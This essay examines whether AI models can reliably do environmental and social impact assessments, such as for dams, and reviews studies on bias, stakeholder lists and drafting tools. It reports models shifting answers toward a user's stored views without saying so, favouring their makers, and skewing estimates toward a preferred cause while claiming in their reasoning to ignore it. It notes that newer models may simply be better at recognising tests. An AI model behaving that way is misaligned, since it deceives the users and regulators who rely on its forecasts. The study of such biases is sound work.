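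On one set of questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87 to 49 percent when a profile was added, Claude Opus 4.5's from 89 to 55, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83 to 24. With neutral text added instead, all eight models scored between 80 and 85 percent, so the profile's length didn't cause the drop. Most models lost less accuracy when the user openly disagreed with them, and GPT-5.2 lost none when the user said its answer was wrong.

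Only 23 to 49 percent of the models' answers mentioned the profile's influence. On a harder set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 was 66 percent accurate with the profile in the question and 65 percent accurate without it. Its accuracy fell to 54 percent when it retrieved the profile from a memory tool, and none of those answers mentioned the profile's influence.

Zhao and colleagues wrote every profile to contradict the right answer, so the profiles are worst cases. A real developer's notes would contradict the evidence only some of the time, but in an impact assessment those contradictions would tend to occur where the stakes are highest. If the stored notes show that a power company's manager thinks fishers exaggerate their losses, the notes could distort the forecast, but only if the fishers are not exaggerating.

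### Picking the best of several runs

An operator can bias the published result even if the model is unbiased. Language models usually give somewhat different answers each time, so the operator can run the assessment repeatedly, publish the most convenient version and delete the others. Bertran and colleagues regard this as the main danger of cheap automated analysis, because each version may be defensible.

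Suppose a model forecasts how much a dam will reduce the fish catch. The true figure is 30 percent, and each run is equally likely to give any figure from 10 to 50 percent, so the model is right on average. If the authority treats a loss below 14 percent as insignificant, each run has a 1 in 10 chance of forecasting an insignificant loss. With n independent runs, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and the lowest forecast averages 10 + 40 ÷ (n + 1) percent.

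| Runs | Chance that at least one forecast is "insignificant" | Average of the lowest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 34% | 18% |
| 9 | 61% | 14% |
| 19 | 86% | 12% |

An operator who runs the model 19 times will usually have an "insignificant" forecast to publish, and someone who read only that forecast would find nothing wrong with it. A developer can choose among honest consultants in the same way, but would rarely commission 19 full assessments, whereas running a model 19 times might take an afternoon. The operator can also write slanted instructions before running the model and then choose among the results.

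However, an authority can rerun a model, which it can't do with a human consultant. If the developer has to hand over the data, the instructions and the name of the model, officials can repeat the assessment 100 times. In the example above, about 95 of those runs would give a higher figure than a published forecast of 12 percent, and the officials would know that the developer had either got a low figure by luck or chosen it from several results.

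Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the documented method from one human team's study of the red-card data and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the result didn't depend on choices the team had left unstated.

Rerunning an assessment requires the same model, which may no longer be available. When So and Imas collected more data in July 2026, they could no longer get two of the models they had used in April. Large infrastructure projects take years to approve, so an authority would have to rerun the assessment soon after receiving it or insist on a model that anyone can download and keep.

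### The maker's stake in the result

The company that made the model is a separate source of bias. If an AI company wants to build a data centre beside the river, or to buy the dam's electricity, and the assessor uses that company's model, the model resembles a consultant who owns shares in the project. This conflict of interest remains whoever the client is. A model's bias towards its maker also affects everyone who uses the model, whereas a consultant's shareholding affects only that consultant's own reports.

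In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether 21 models from seven companies favoured the company that made them. They registered their method in advance, then asked the models to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other AI models, which weren't told whose answers they were grading, scored how favourable each answer was to the company. Finke and Casper compared each company's models with other companies' models on the same stories, to account for some companies having behaved worse than others.

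A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were as favourable as possible about their maker and as unfavourable as possible about everyone else. The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no such bias for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The effect on any single answer is small, and a user would be unlikely to notice it.

For all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model tested had the least. Newer models may be fairer, or they may be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper can't say why the bias exists. A company might train it in on purpose or cause it by accident, for example by training on documents its own staff wrote. A model might also develop the aim of protecting its maker without being trained to.

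*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports similar bias in practical advice. In one test, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

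Another of their tests more closely resembles how an assessor picks evidence. A user with an interesting job at one AI company was offered a duller, better-paid job at another, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that people can reshape dull jobs into more meaningful ones, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 percent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries also made the paper sound more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. A reader who checked the citation would find a real paper. Similarly, a reader of an impact statement can check the studies a consultant cites but not the ones left out.

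Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1 percent of these answers. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55 percent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 6 percent when the user already worked there. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results probably make Claude look worse than its competitors.

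Bias from a model's training doesn't always favour a company. Betley and colleagues also asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. They set the threshold so that an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 landed there about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 percent. Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the donation, while revising the estimate until it fell on the good side.

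If the same thing happened in an impact assessment, a model might overstate the harm to condors to protect them, which would bias the forecast against the developer who is paying for it. An authority should distrust that forecast too. Consultants who see themselves as environmentalists could have the same bias, but few would keep it if it lost them clients, a pressure that a model doesn't face.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

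The researchers tried several ways of reducing these biases. The investment advice results in the table come from the four models that So and Imas could still use. Without any remedy, the extra cut for these models was 9.7 points.

| Remedy | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that the bonus is a conflict of interest and must not affect its advice | Investment advice | Extra cut fell to 1.9 points |
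| Ask the model to state any conflicts of interest first | Investment advice | Fell to about 7.3 points, possibly by chance |
| Tell the model to consider all stakeholders | Investment advice | No clear change |
| Say that an external auditor will review the advice | Investment advice | No clear change |
| Have a second model remove the user's preferences | Questions about company accounts | Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 24% to 61%, against 83% with no profile |
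| Tell the model to load only the questions and answers, without the authors' names | Grading answers | No remaining bias in either system tested |

Telling the model to consider all stakeholders is the remedy most like AI impact accounting, and it had no measurable effect. A full table of harms by group might do better, because So and Imas added only one sentence to the instructions and the model still gave a single recommendation. But the result is a reason not to assume that an assessment is fair just because it lists everyone.

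Naming the exact conflict worked much better than a general reminder. But somebody has to know about the conflict and be willing to write it down, and the operator with the conflict often writes the instructions. An authority could require standard wording, such as a statement that the developer profits if the dam goes ahead and that this must not affect the forecast.

The grading test suggests that removing information is more reliable than asking a model to ignore it. Betley and colleagues asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Both agents favoured answers attributed to more capable models. They also tended to favour answers attributed to their own maker's models, although Codex did so on only one of the two sets of questions.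 Telling the agents to load only what they needed for a fair judgement removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them exactly which columns to load, excluding the model names, removed it in both.

A consultant always knows who is paying, but an authority could give a model the river data and the dam's design without naming the developer. The model might still guess that a power company had written most of the documents, and an operator could still run it several times and pick a result. To prevent such picking, the authority would have to run the model itself, with the instructions and number of runs fixed in advance. This would be the closest equivalent to Gujarat's system, in which the factories no longer chose their auditors. Averaging the runs would also stop anyone from choosing the lowest, but would leave any bias that all the runs share.

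### From company accounts to rivers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies who commissions an environmental or social assessment and measures the effect on the forecasts. The nearest studies are about models' general attitudes. *Greener Than Humans* (2026) notes that models may understate or overstate the effects of climate change depending on who asks. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) cites Kuehne and Basler, who found that models answering questions about infrastructure stressed social aspects and often gave too little space to environmental and economic ones. This bias could distort a dam assessment regardless of who commissioned it.

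The effect could be larger in an impact assessment than in the financial tests, because scoping and judging significance leave more room for a preference to affect the answer than questions about company accounts, which each had one right answer. It could also be smaller, since models may have learned to be careful about environmental harm. None of these experiments gave the same task to human consultants, so they can't show whether a model is easier to influence than a person.

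Researchers could test this directly, at little expense, by giving a model the same data about a dam and telling it that its client was the power company, the fishing villages or the licensing authority, then comparing the forecasts over many runs. Allen and Peterson recommend a similar check for any analysis: repeat it with opposite goals and see whether the answer changes. To find out which forecast was most accurate, the researchers would need a dam with a known outcome that the model hadn't read about. Otherwise the model might repeat what it had read, as some agents did in early trials by Bertran and colleagues when they repeated the published findings on red cards instead of analysing the data.

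## Can AI identify affected groups and judge harms to them?

Even a model that no client has influenced can leave herders off its list of stakeholders, or include them and misjudge what they would lose. Testers can grade such a list for plausibility, the share of listed groups that seem reasonable to a reader, or for recall, the share of affected groups that appear on the list. Suppose a dam would harm ten groups, and a model lists six of them and no others. The list scores 100 percent for plausibility but only 60 percent for recall, and a reader could not tell from the list that four groups are missing.

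Most published tests measure plausibility or something close to it. For example, paid workers judged 76.5 percent of SafetyAnalyst's stakeholders plausible. A tester needs only the list and some readers to measure plausibility, but has to know who was really affected to measure recall, the share of affected groups that the list includes.

Ofsa and Topcu (2025), in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, came closer to measuring recall. They wrote their own list of 12 stakeholders for a crewed NASA mission to the dwarf planet Ceres, then compared it with the lists that ChatGPT-3.5 produced in 25 conversations. The model found about seven of the 12 on average, though which ones it found varied between conversations. It did well with people and organisations that an engineer could talk to, but poorly with outside systems and the physical environment,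 even though the prompt asked for both. ChatGPT-3.5 is obsolete, and a current model would probably find more. The test also couldn't reveal groups that both the model and the researchers had missed.

### Nine places on the list

*Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) used language models to predict how different groups would see the risks of three AI systems. One helps decide whether a patient needs surgery, one drives a car, and one blocks suspicious bank transactions.

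For each system, GPT-4o named three groups of users, three groups directly affected and three indirectly affected. The users of the surgery system were surgeons, primary care doctors and radiologists. The directly affected groups were patients who need surgery, patients with chronic conditions and patients with acute injuries. The indirectly affected groups were family members, nurses and hospital administrators.

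The researchers inserted each group's name into a one-line description of the system, such as surgeons using the diagnosis assistant, and had each description reworded in six ways. A tool built on a language model then picked the risks that applied to each wording from a standard catalogue, which includes data bias and harmful output. The researchers kept a risk for a group only if the tool picked it for every wording that had produced any risks. They counted a conflict whenever they kept a risk for at least one group but not all.

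| AI system | Groups | Risks | Risks in conflict | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 | 66% |
| Surgery decisions | 9 | 47 | 10 | 21% |
| Self-driving car | 9 | 25 | 14 | 56% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that stakeholders' roles strongly affect how they perceive risk. But the researchers did not ask any real surgeons, patients or bank customers. The only information the tool received about a group was its name, so the conflict rates measure how much the output changed when a few words changed. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real ones.

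A fixed-length list can leave people out. If a model had nine places for a dam, it might name the power company, the grid operator and the irrigation authority as users, then valley farmers, fishers and city households, then building workers, shopkeepers and farmers downstream. Those are all sensible choices, but herders and people in the path of the canals, who would come tenth and eleventh, would be left out.

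The filter can remove real harms to the groups that remain. Yadav and colleagues made it strict so that it would discard risks that appeared only because of a particular wording, and they say users can relax it. If the tool had a 90 percent chance of spotting a real risk under each wording, independently, it would have only a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of spotting it under all six, so the filter would discard almost half of such risks.

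The same filter can produce conflicts where none exist. If nine groups all face that risk, and each has a 53 percent chance of keeping it, then more than 99 percent of the time some groups would keep it while others lose it, and the method would report a conflict. The filter also ignores wordings that produced no risks, so a group with risks under only one wording keeps all of them, which makes the test easiest to pass where the tool is least consistent.

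The table lists eight groups for the fraud system because the researchers dropped a ninth, for which the model produced no risks under any wording. That group may have been safe, but the model may also have lacked the information to identify a risk. In an impact assessment, a group with no predicted harms should be kept and checked again, because deleting it would hide that anyone had considered it.

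### Cutting a long list to four

People can also shorten a list that a model has written. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, asked GPT-4 who has a stake in AI for diagnosing disease and for hiring. GPT-4 proposed many roles, and the researchers kept four for each use, partly for practical reasons. The four for diagnosis were patients, marginalised patient groups, developers and the healthcare institution. They did not include nurses or families, who were both on GPT-4o's list for the surgery system.

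GPT-4 then generated 40 short scenarios, one for each combination of the two uses, four stakeholders and five types of bias, such as training data that underrepresents some patients. The researchers refined the scenarios and recruited 251 students from two European universities. Each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a set list. For patients, respondents most often chose diminished health and well-being, which 47 to 80 percent picked, depending on the type of bias.

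In four of the five diagnosis scenarios about the healthcare institution, at least half of respondents chose diminished health and well-being as the harm to the institution too. An institution has no health of its own, and Tantalaki and colleagues interpret the answer as damage to its reputation, which wasn't among the options. People can agree on an answer because the form lacks a better one, so agreement is weak evidence that a harm rating is right.

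GPT-4 also answered the questions for every scenario, but the researchers pooled its answers with the students' without comparing the two. *ECHO* therefore can't show whether the model judges harm as people do, though it suggests that comparison for future work. Most of the students were also answering on behalf of other people, since few could have been hospital managers or professional developers. The pattern of harms differed between types of bias in five of the eight combinations of use and stakeholder under a lenient statistical test, but in only one under the usual 5 percent standard.

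Specific groups can also get merged into broad categories when researchers consult real people. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public who should act against the harms of AI-generated news. People named legislators, editors and particular companies, which the researchers merged into broad categories such as government. That does little damage in a summary for policymakers, but merging tenants with landowners in a dam assessment could hide who loses a home without compensation.

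### Letting the list grow

A model can also keep extending its list of stakeholders. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) started with either five general roles, such as developer and regulator, or about 30 specific ones. A language model playing each role named others with a stake in the system, those roles named more, and software merged near-duplicates. The researchers linked the simulated stakeholders in a network of tight clusters with a few connections between them. Each stakeholder read its neighbours' ideas before proposing risks. The final ranking favoured risks from roles that connected separate clusters, such as a parent or a clinical pharmacist.

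Zhou and colleagues used a companion chatbot as the test case. Their comparisons were a single model acting as an expert, a group of simulated stakeholders without a network, and 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in eight workshops. Five specialists in AI ethics rated risks on several scales, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores out of five. One score combined qualities such as plausibility and severity, and novelty was scored separately.

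| System | Combined score | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Simulated stakeholders, no network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Network, fixed list of 5 roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Network, fixed list of about 30 roles | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Network, list grown from 5 roles | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Network, list grown from about 30 roles | 3.94 | 3.42 |

With five fixed roles, the elaborate network did no better than a single model. Most of the gain came from adding roles, and a list that started with five roles and grew did slightly better than one that started with 30. This is good evidence against fixing the number of groups in advance, at least for this chatbot.

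The novelty scores warrant more caution. Zhou and colleagues scored novelty by matching the systems' output to the practitioners' 244 risks, so a system got no credit for a real harm that no practitioner had thought of. The top-rated novel risk, from the simulated parent, was that users might rely on the chatbot so much that their social lives suffer. The practitioners had also listed overreliance, and the researchers note that earlier studies had documented it.

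The matching also gives a rough measure of recall, though for risks rather than groups. Of the practitioners' 244 risks, 108 (44 percent) matched a risk from at least one of the systems. A single workshop may have found a smaller share. If no risk came up in more than one of the eight workshops, each workshop found about 30 on average, or an eighth of the total. The practitioners' list also isn't a record of actual harm, so some of the unmatched risks may never occur.

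In a second experiment, 11 teams of chatbot users, 40 people in all and mostly from non-Western backgrounds, brainstormed risks. The six teams that started from a report of the network's risks added an average of 21.1 of their own, and the five that started from the practitioners' risks added 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from the further consequences of these. The network's report may have helped partly because it was easier to read, with full sentences about what might happen to a user, while the practitioners' report had entries as brief as "Possibilities of scams". Nobody checked whether the extra risks were realistic, and 11 teams is a small sample.

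Zhou and colleagues recommend the system only as preparation for meetings with real people and say nobody should give its output to a regulator in place of stakeholders' own evidence.

### The same advice for different people

A list of affected groups can include everyone and still be too coarse to judge harm. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Professionals in those fields invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, with details such as income, debts, illnesses and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

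Without a client profile, the answers' safety ratings averaged about 5, which the scale defines as safe. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers' ratings fell to about 3, or somewhat unsafe. For clients of medium vulnerability, ratings of health advice fell to about 4 and ratings of financial advice hardly changed. For clients of low vulnerability, the answers were rated 5 to 6, so the generic rating slightly understated how safe the advice was for them.

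The researchers tested whether vulnerable users would get safer advice if they described their situation, by adding one, three or five facts about the client to the question. The rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals thought most relevant and those that users said they were most likely to mention, partly because the two sets were much the same.

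No human expert checked o3's ratings. A model that has just read about somebody's debts and illness might rate any advice lower, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But each comparison used identical answers, so the drop came entirely from the information given to the judge. A model that rates a dam's harm to "residents" may similarly base its rating on an average household and understate the harm to a widow who farms without legal title.

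### Models that play members of a group

An AI company could try to add this detail by having a model answer as if it were the widow or a fisher. Researchers have tested such role-play mostly on opinion surveys, where they can compare the model's answers with those of real people.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models make groups far too uniform, and calls the simulated population a "caricature". In a long-running American survey, people's political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but in the models' simulated answers, political views explained 60 to 69 percent. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent for real people and up to 67 percent for a model.

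*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity changed the model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error, and the change didn't reliably bring them closer to the new group's real views. Race had the weakest effect. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) suggests the effect is small because training on human feedback can fix certain opinions so firmly that they barely change with the person the model is playing.

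Both results can be true. Suppose two groups of real people answer a question on a ten-point scale. Their averages are 4 and 6, but people within each group disagree so much that group membership explains only 10 percent of the variation. A model answering as members of these groups gives averages of 4.8 and 5.2, with almost no disagreement within either group, so membership explains 67 percent of the variation. The model has shrunk the gap between the groups to a fifth of its real size and has also stereotyped each group.

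In a dam assessment, simulated fishers might all object for the same reason. The simulation would then miss the fisher who wants a job at the power station and the one who fears losing a burial ground more than losing income. Researchers are improving the methods, but even *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which presents a better one, warns against using simulated samples in place of real surveys, particularly for groups that appear little in the training data. Impact assessments also tend to overlook these kinds of people.

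### Forecasting measured effects

Models do better when they forecast the results of a programme directly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked what effects the researchers would find. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers.

Vivalt took steps to keep the models from using results from their training data. Each model forecast results only for studies whose findings first became public after its training data ended, and had no web access. Vivalt also searched for earlier mentions of the findings, such as in seminars, and asked the models to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the studies in the sample, but did recognise some studies that Vivalt had already excluded.

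The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If household incomes in a district had a standard deviation of $1,000, that would be a miss of $53. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Astra's mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting that average and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

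The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Each gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges did so between 75 and 83 percent of the time. This is an advantage over consultants' impact forecasts, which often give no range.

A dam is a harder case than most of these trials. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. The effects were mostly small, and many resembled ones economists had already studied. The trials' participants had also already been chosen, so the models had to predict what would happen to them but didn't have to work out which people to consider.

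There is less evidence on subgroups. Vivalt's questions include effects on particular subgroups, but the main results combine these with the other questions. A forecast that is right on average can still be wrong for every group. If a programme raises men's incomes by $200 and women's not at all, a forecast of $100 for each matches the average of the two groups but is wrong by $100 for both. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which models predicted the results of economic field experiments but were less accurate when the experiments involved gender, ethnicity or social norms.

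Realistic role-play doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) used data on 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 interventions meant to change beliefs, support for policies or behaviour. Some changes that brought the simulated answers closer to real people's answers made the estimated effects less accurate. A model may accurately estimate how many villagers distrust the power company today but not how many would change their minds after losing their land. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) adds that models that find an experiment's main effects may still overestimate their size.

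### The case for a long, cheap list

The best argument for AI impact accounting is that full assessments are expensive, and consultants like those in Cambodia may cut hearings and fieldwork to save money. A model can list 40 groups in a minute and extend the list as far as anyone wants. Even if half the listed groups turn out to be unaffected, the list could still be worth having, because checking a wrong entry may take an official only a phone call, while leaving out an affected group can lead to thousands of people losing their livelihoods.

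An AI-generated list of affected groups would probably have helped in some of the cases that dam planners got wrong. A model given the plans for a dam with hundreds of kilometres of canals would very likely list the people living in the canals' path. But the planners of Sardar Sarovar knew about the canals and still left those people out of the count, partly because of how they defined displacement. A longer list wouldn't have forced them to change that definition, though it would have made the omission harder to excuse if people outside the project could read it.

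A model also can't find people whom no document mentions, such as families who graze animals in a valley for two months a year. A consultant who visits in the right season might meet them. If a model does list "seasonal herders", its entry doesn't show whether there are any, how many there are or where they go when the grass runs out. Finding that out still requires a survey, which is the expensive part of an assessment.

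The saving may disappear if officials treat the list as finished. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) gives an example in which a model asked a generic question about an organisation's potential partners and missed something an expert would have asked about. According to the paper, an analysis without expert review can be consistent and still incomplete. De and Imine (2026), in *A Human-LLM Teaming Framework for Privacy Risk Analysis*, propose that the model draft the consequences and affected groups and that experts then look for what is missing. That seems sensible, but they illustrate it with a hypothetical welfare scheme and don't test whether the experts find the gaps. A tidy list of 40 groups might even make people less inclined to look for others.

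### How to measure recall

Researchers could test all this on finished projects. They could give a model the original plans for a dam, with everything the planners knew at the time, and ask who would be affected. They could then compare its list with the groups the dam affected, including those the official assessment missed. No one seems to have published such a test for environmental or social assessments.

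The researchers would need a reference list of affected groups from outside the test, drawn from resettlement records, compensation claims, court cases and later surveys. Merging the lists from all the methods under test would not be enough. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) has this limitation in a similar task, finding relevant research papers. Its reference list of 316 papers contains only those that at least one of the original methods proposed, so it omits any that they all missed. Seven of the 316 appeared in only one of the nine sets of results, and people had found all seven. Even independent records will omit groups that never managed to protest or sue, so measured recall will tend to be too high.

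The biggest threat to the test is that a model could recall the answer. Any current model was trained on text about Sardar Sarovar and could list the canal families without working out who would be affected. Changing the dam's name wouldn't help much, because the river, height and dates would identify it. It would be safer to follow Vivalt's approach and use projects whose missing groups became known only after the model's training ended. Obscure projects with paper records would also work, perhaps including some of the American mines whose impact documents were hard to find.

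The researchers could also check for memorization by removing the canals from the plans and running the model again. If it still listed people displaced by canals, it would be using memorized information about the real project. If it no longer listed them, it would probably be reasoning from the plans.

Scoring should account for the size of each group. At Sardar Sarovar, a list that included the 205,000 people in the last official estimate but missed the 157,000 or more displaced by the canals would have found at most 57 percent of the total. The entries would also have to be specific. "Local communities" shouldn't count as finding the fishers of three particular villages, because it covers everyone in the valley and a surveyor couldn't use it to identify them.

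A model could raise its recall by listing every conceivable group, so the researchers should report recall for the first 10, 20 and 40 entries, along with the share of those entries that were actually affected. They should run the model several times, because its lists vary between runs. They should also give the same plans to human consultants with a realistic budget, and to someone with a one-page checklist of the groups that past dam assessments missed. If the checklist did as well as the model, an authority could use the checklist and spend the savings on visiting the valley.

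## What has happened where AI already does the work

US agencies have begun to use AI in environmental reviews, although nobody seems to have tested whether it finds the groups that earlier assessments missed. One programme is PermitAI, a set of tools that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is building with money from the US Department of Energy. Battelle, the contractor that developed the 1972 system of 78 weighted parameters, runs the laboratory.

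PermitAI draws on more than 120,000 documents from reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, according to PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). The documents cover more than fifty years, and most used to be in separate archives that nobody could search together. Officials can now search them in plain language. Other tools sort public comments and help draft parts of impact statements.

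### The drafting test

*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes a test that PNNL and OpenAI built to find out how well AI agents write these documents. The test has 102 tasks drawn from 22 published impact statements, and each task is to write one section, such as the one on noise or water. Nineteen experts who had drafted impact statements wrote the instructions and the marking criteria.

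The instructions are very detailed. For a task describing land use and scenery at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, the expert asked for five paragraphs, with the second covering the landscape, the buildings the public can see and the lights at night. Each task also comes with a list of the documents behind the published section, six on average. Someone has therefore already done the scoping. A similar task for a dam might ask for a paragraph on each of three fishing villages, and an agent could complete it perfectly without considering whether herders use the valley.

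The researchers tested three agents that can plan their work, open documents, search the web and revise their drafts. Each agent wrote five drafts per task. Three AI judges compared the drafts with the published section and scored them from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, structure and references. A 3 means partly correct with some omissions, and a 4 means mostly correct.

For 25 of the tasks, the expert who had written the task scored one draft from each agent, without knowing which agent had produced it. Each was the draft the AI judges had scored highest of the five, so the experts' scores may overstate how well the agents usually perform.

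| Agent | AI judges: overall | AI judges: accuracy | Experts: overall | Experts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 3.75 | 3.47 | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 3.27 | 2.92 | 3.19 | 3.06 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 2.90 | 2.62 | 3.43 | 3.30 |

The AI judges were the same models that powered the agents, but this doesn't explain the ranking, because all three put Claude Code first. The experts also put Claude Code first, but they preferred Gemini CLI to Codex CLI while the judges preferred Codex CLI, so the two rankings agreed less than Acharya and colleagues say. On a typical draft, a judge's score differed from the expert's by between half a point and nearly a full point, which is as large as most of the gaps between agents. The judges' scores may be good enough to pick the best agent, but a single score isn't reliable enough for an official to decide whether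 a particular section is sound.

The AI judges scored all three agents higher for clarity than for accuracy (4.54 against 3.47 for Claude Code). Clear writing can make errors harder to catch, because a reviewer may take it as a sign of careful work. The experts thought several of Claude Code's sections were at least as good as the published ones, but also found them wordy, which matters in documents that already run to hundreds of pages.

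The agents used models from 2025, and AI companies have since released better ones, so a current agent would probably score higher. The agents could also search the web, where the published statements were available, and Acharya and colleagues don't report checking whether an agent had found the section it was supposed to write.

### How much time the drafts save

OpenAI (2026) says the experts found that agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time. This is an estimate of potential savings. The research paper reports the agents' average working time, roughly 8 to 14 minutes per section, but not how long an expert takes to finish a section with and without an agent's draft. The experts also said that fixing some of Codex CLI's drafts would take more work than writing the sections from scratch.

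OpenAI sells the model behind one of the agents, so it has an interest in a high figure, though it also helped build a test on which a competitor's agent scored highest. It expects approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall "from months to weeks", which goes much further than its estimate. If a review takes 24 months and drafting takes 8 of them, cutting drafting time by 15 percent saves 1.2 months, or 5 percent of the total. Most of the rest would be fieldwork, modelling, consultation and waiting for decisions, which faster drafting doesn't shorten.

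### Accurate drafts and accurate forecasts

In this test, "accuracy" means whether an answer contains the facts that the expert asked for and that the published statement gives, not whether the forecast came true. An agent that reproduced the overoptimistic water forecasts from the American metal mines would get full marks for them.

Many of the tasks involve no forecast. Of the 100 that the researchers sorted by type, 53 only describe the present state of a place, such as its air quality or wildlife. Another 40 include the project's effects, and 7 cover its purpose, the alternatives or mitigation.

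The evidence on which sections are harder for agents is mixed. The AI judges gave the agents similar or higher scores on sections that take people more effort. The experts found that simple descriptions, such as those of air quality, were the most reliably usable, and that quality varied more in sections that needed analysis or judgement. I trust the experts more here, because the AI judges compared each draft with a published text, which rewards matching that text, while the experts judged whether they could use the draft.

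OpenAI also warns that if the source documents are incomplete, inconsistent or out of date, a model may not flag this unless asked. An agent working from a fish survey done in the wrong season, as allegedly happened at Flora Bank, would probably write a clear, well-referenced section that omits the fish the survey missed.

### Drafting from old statements

A model that drafts from past statements could repeat their omissions. Hardly any of the statements in the seven-country review considered whether harms from several projects might make each other worse, so an agent that looks up ten past sections on cumulative impacts as examples will probably find that all ten ignore the question. This is an inference, since no published study seems to have measured whether models do this, and DraftNEPABench doesn't test it because its agents worked from documents chosen for each task.

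The collection doesn't help users avoid the bad examples. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, an environmental group, reports that presenters at a PNNL webinar acknowledged that PermitAI doesn't track whether a past document was challenged in court, whether a judge found it inadequate, or whether its information is out of date. The group warns that the tools may "reproduce old mistakes at a faster pace". Labeling the documents that judges found inadequate would be an easy partial remedy, although most weak statements never reach a judge.

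Old documents can also cite little science. *Exploring the science and data foundation for Federal public lands decisions* counted the sources in 70 environmental assessments that the federal Bureau of Land Management completed in Colorado between 2015 and 2019. US agencies write these shorter documents for projects without an obvious major impact. The assessments cited 17 documents on average, and at least one cited none. Half of the citations were to science. A new draft based on several of these assessments might look well supported but rely on a handful of studies.

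Software could also use the same collection to find omissions. If 30 past dam statements mention people who graze animals on the valley floor and a new draft doesn't, the software could flag the omission so the official can ask why. That would be more useful than faster drafting, and it would be easy to test by removing one affected group from a set of finished statements and measuring how often the software detects the omission.

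### Beyond drafting

The Trump administration is spending about $14 million on AI for permits at three more agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026). Emily Domenech, who directs the federal council that awarded the money, described the work as mundane, "like somebody literally copying and pasting something from one spreadsheet to another". Much of it fits that description. The Coast Guard will replace a bridge permit system in which staff copy text from applicants' forms by hand and make mistakes. The Army Corps of Engineers expects a new workflow system to save 42,000 hours a year, the work of 21 full-time staff.

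The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which supports broadband networks, wants AI to help decide whether a project needs a full impact statement or only the shorter assessment. An error at this stage, called screening, can hide a harm completely because nobody then studies it. The agency forecasts that its tool could cut the time for an assessment by 3 to 60 days and the cost by up to half, but nobody has reported results yet.

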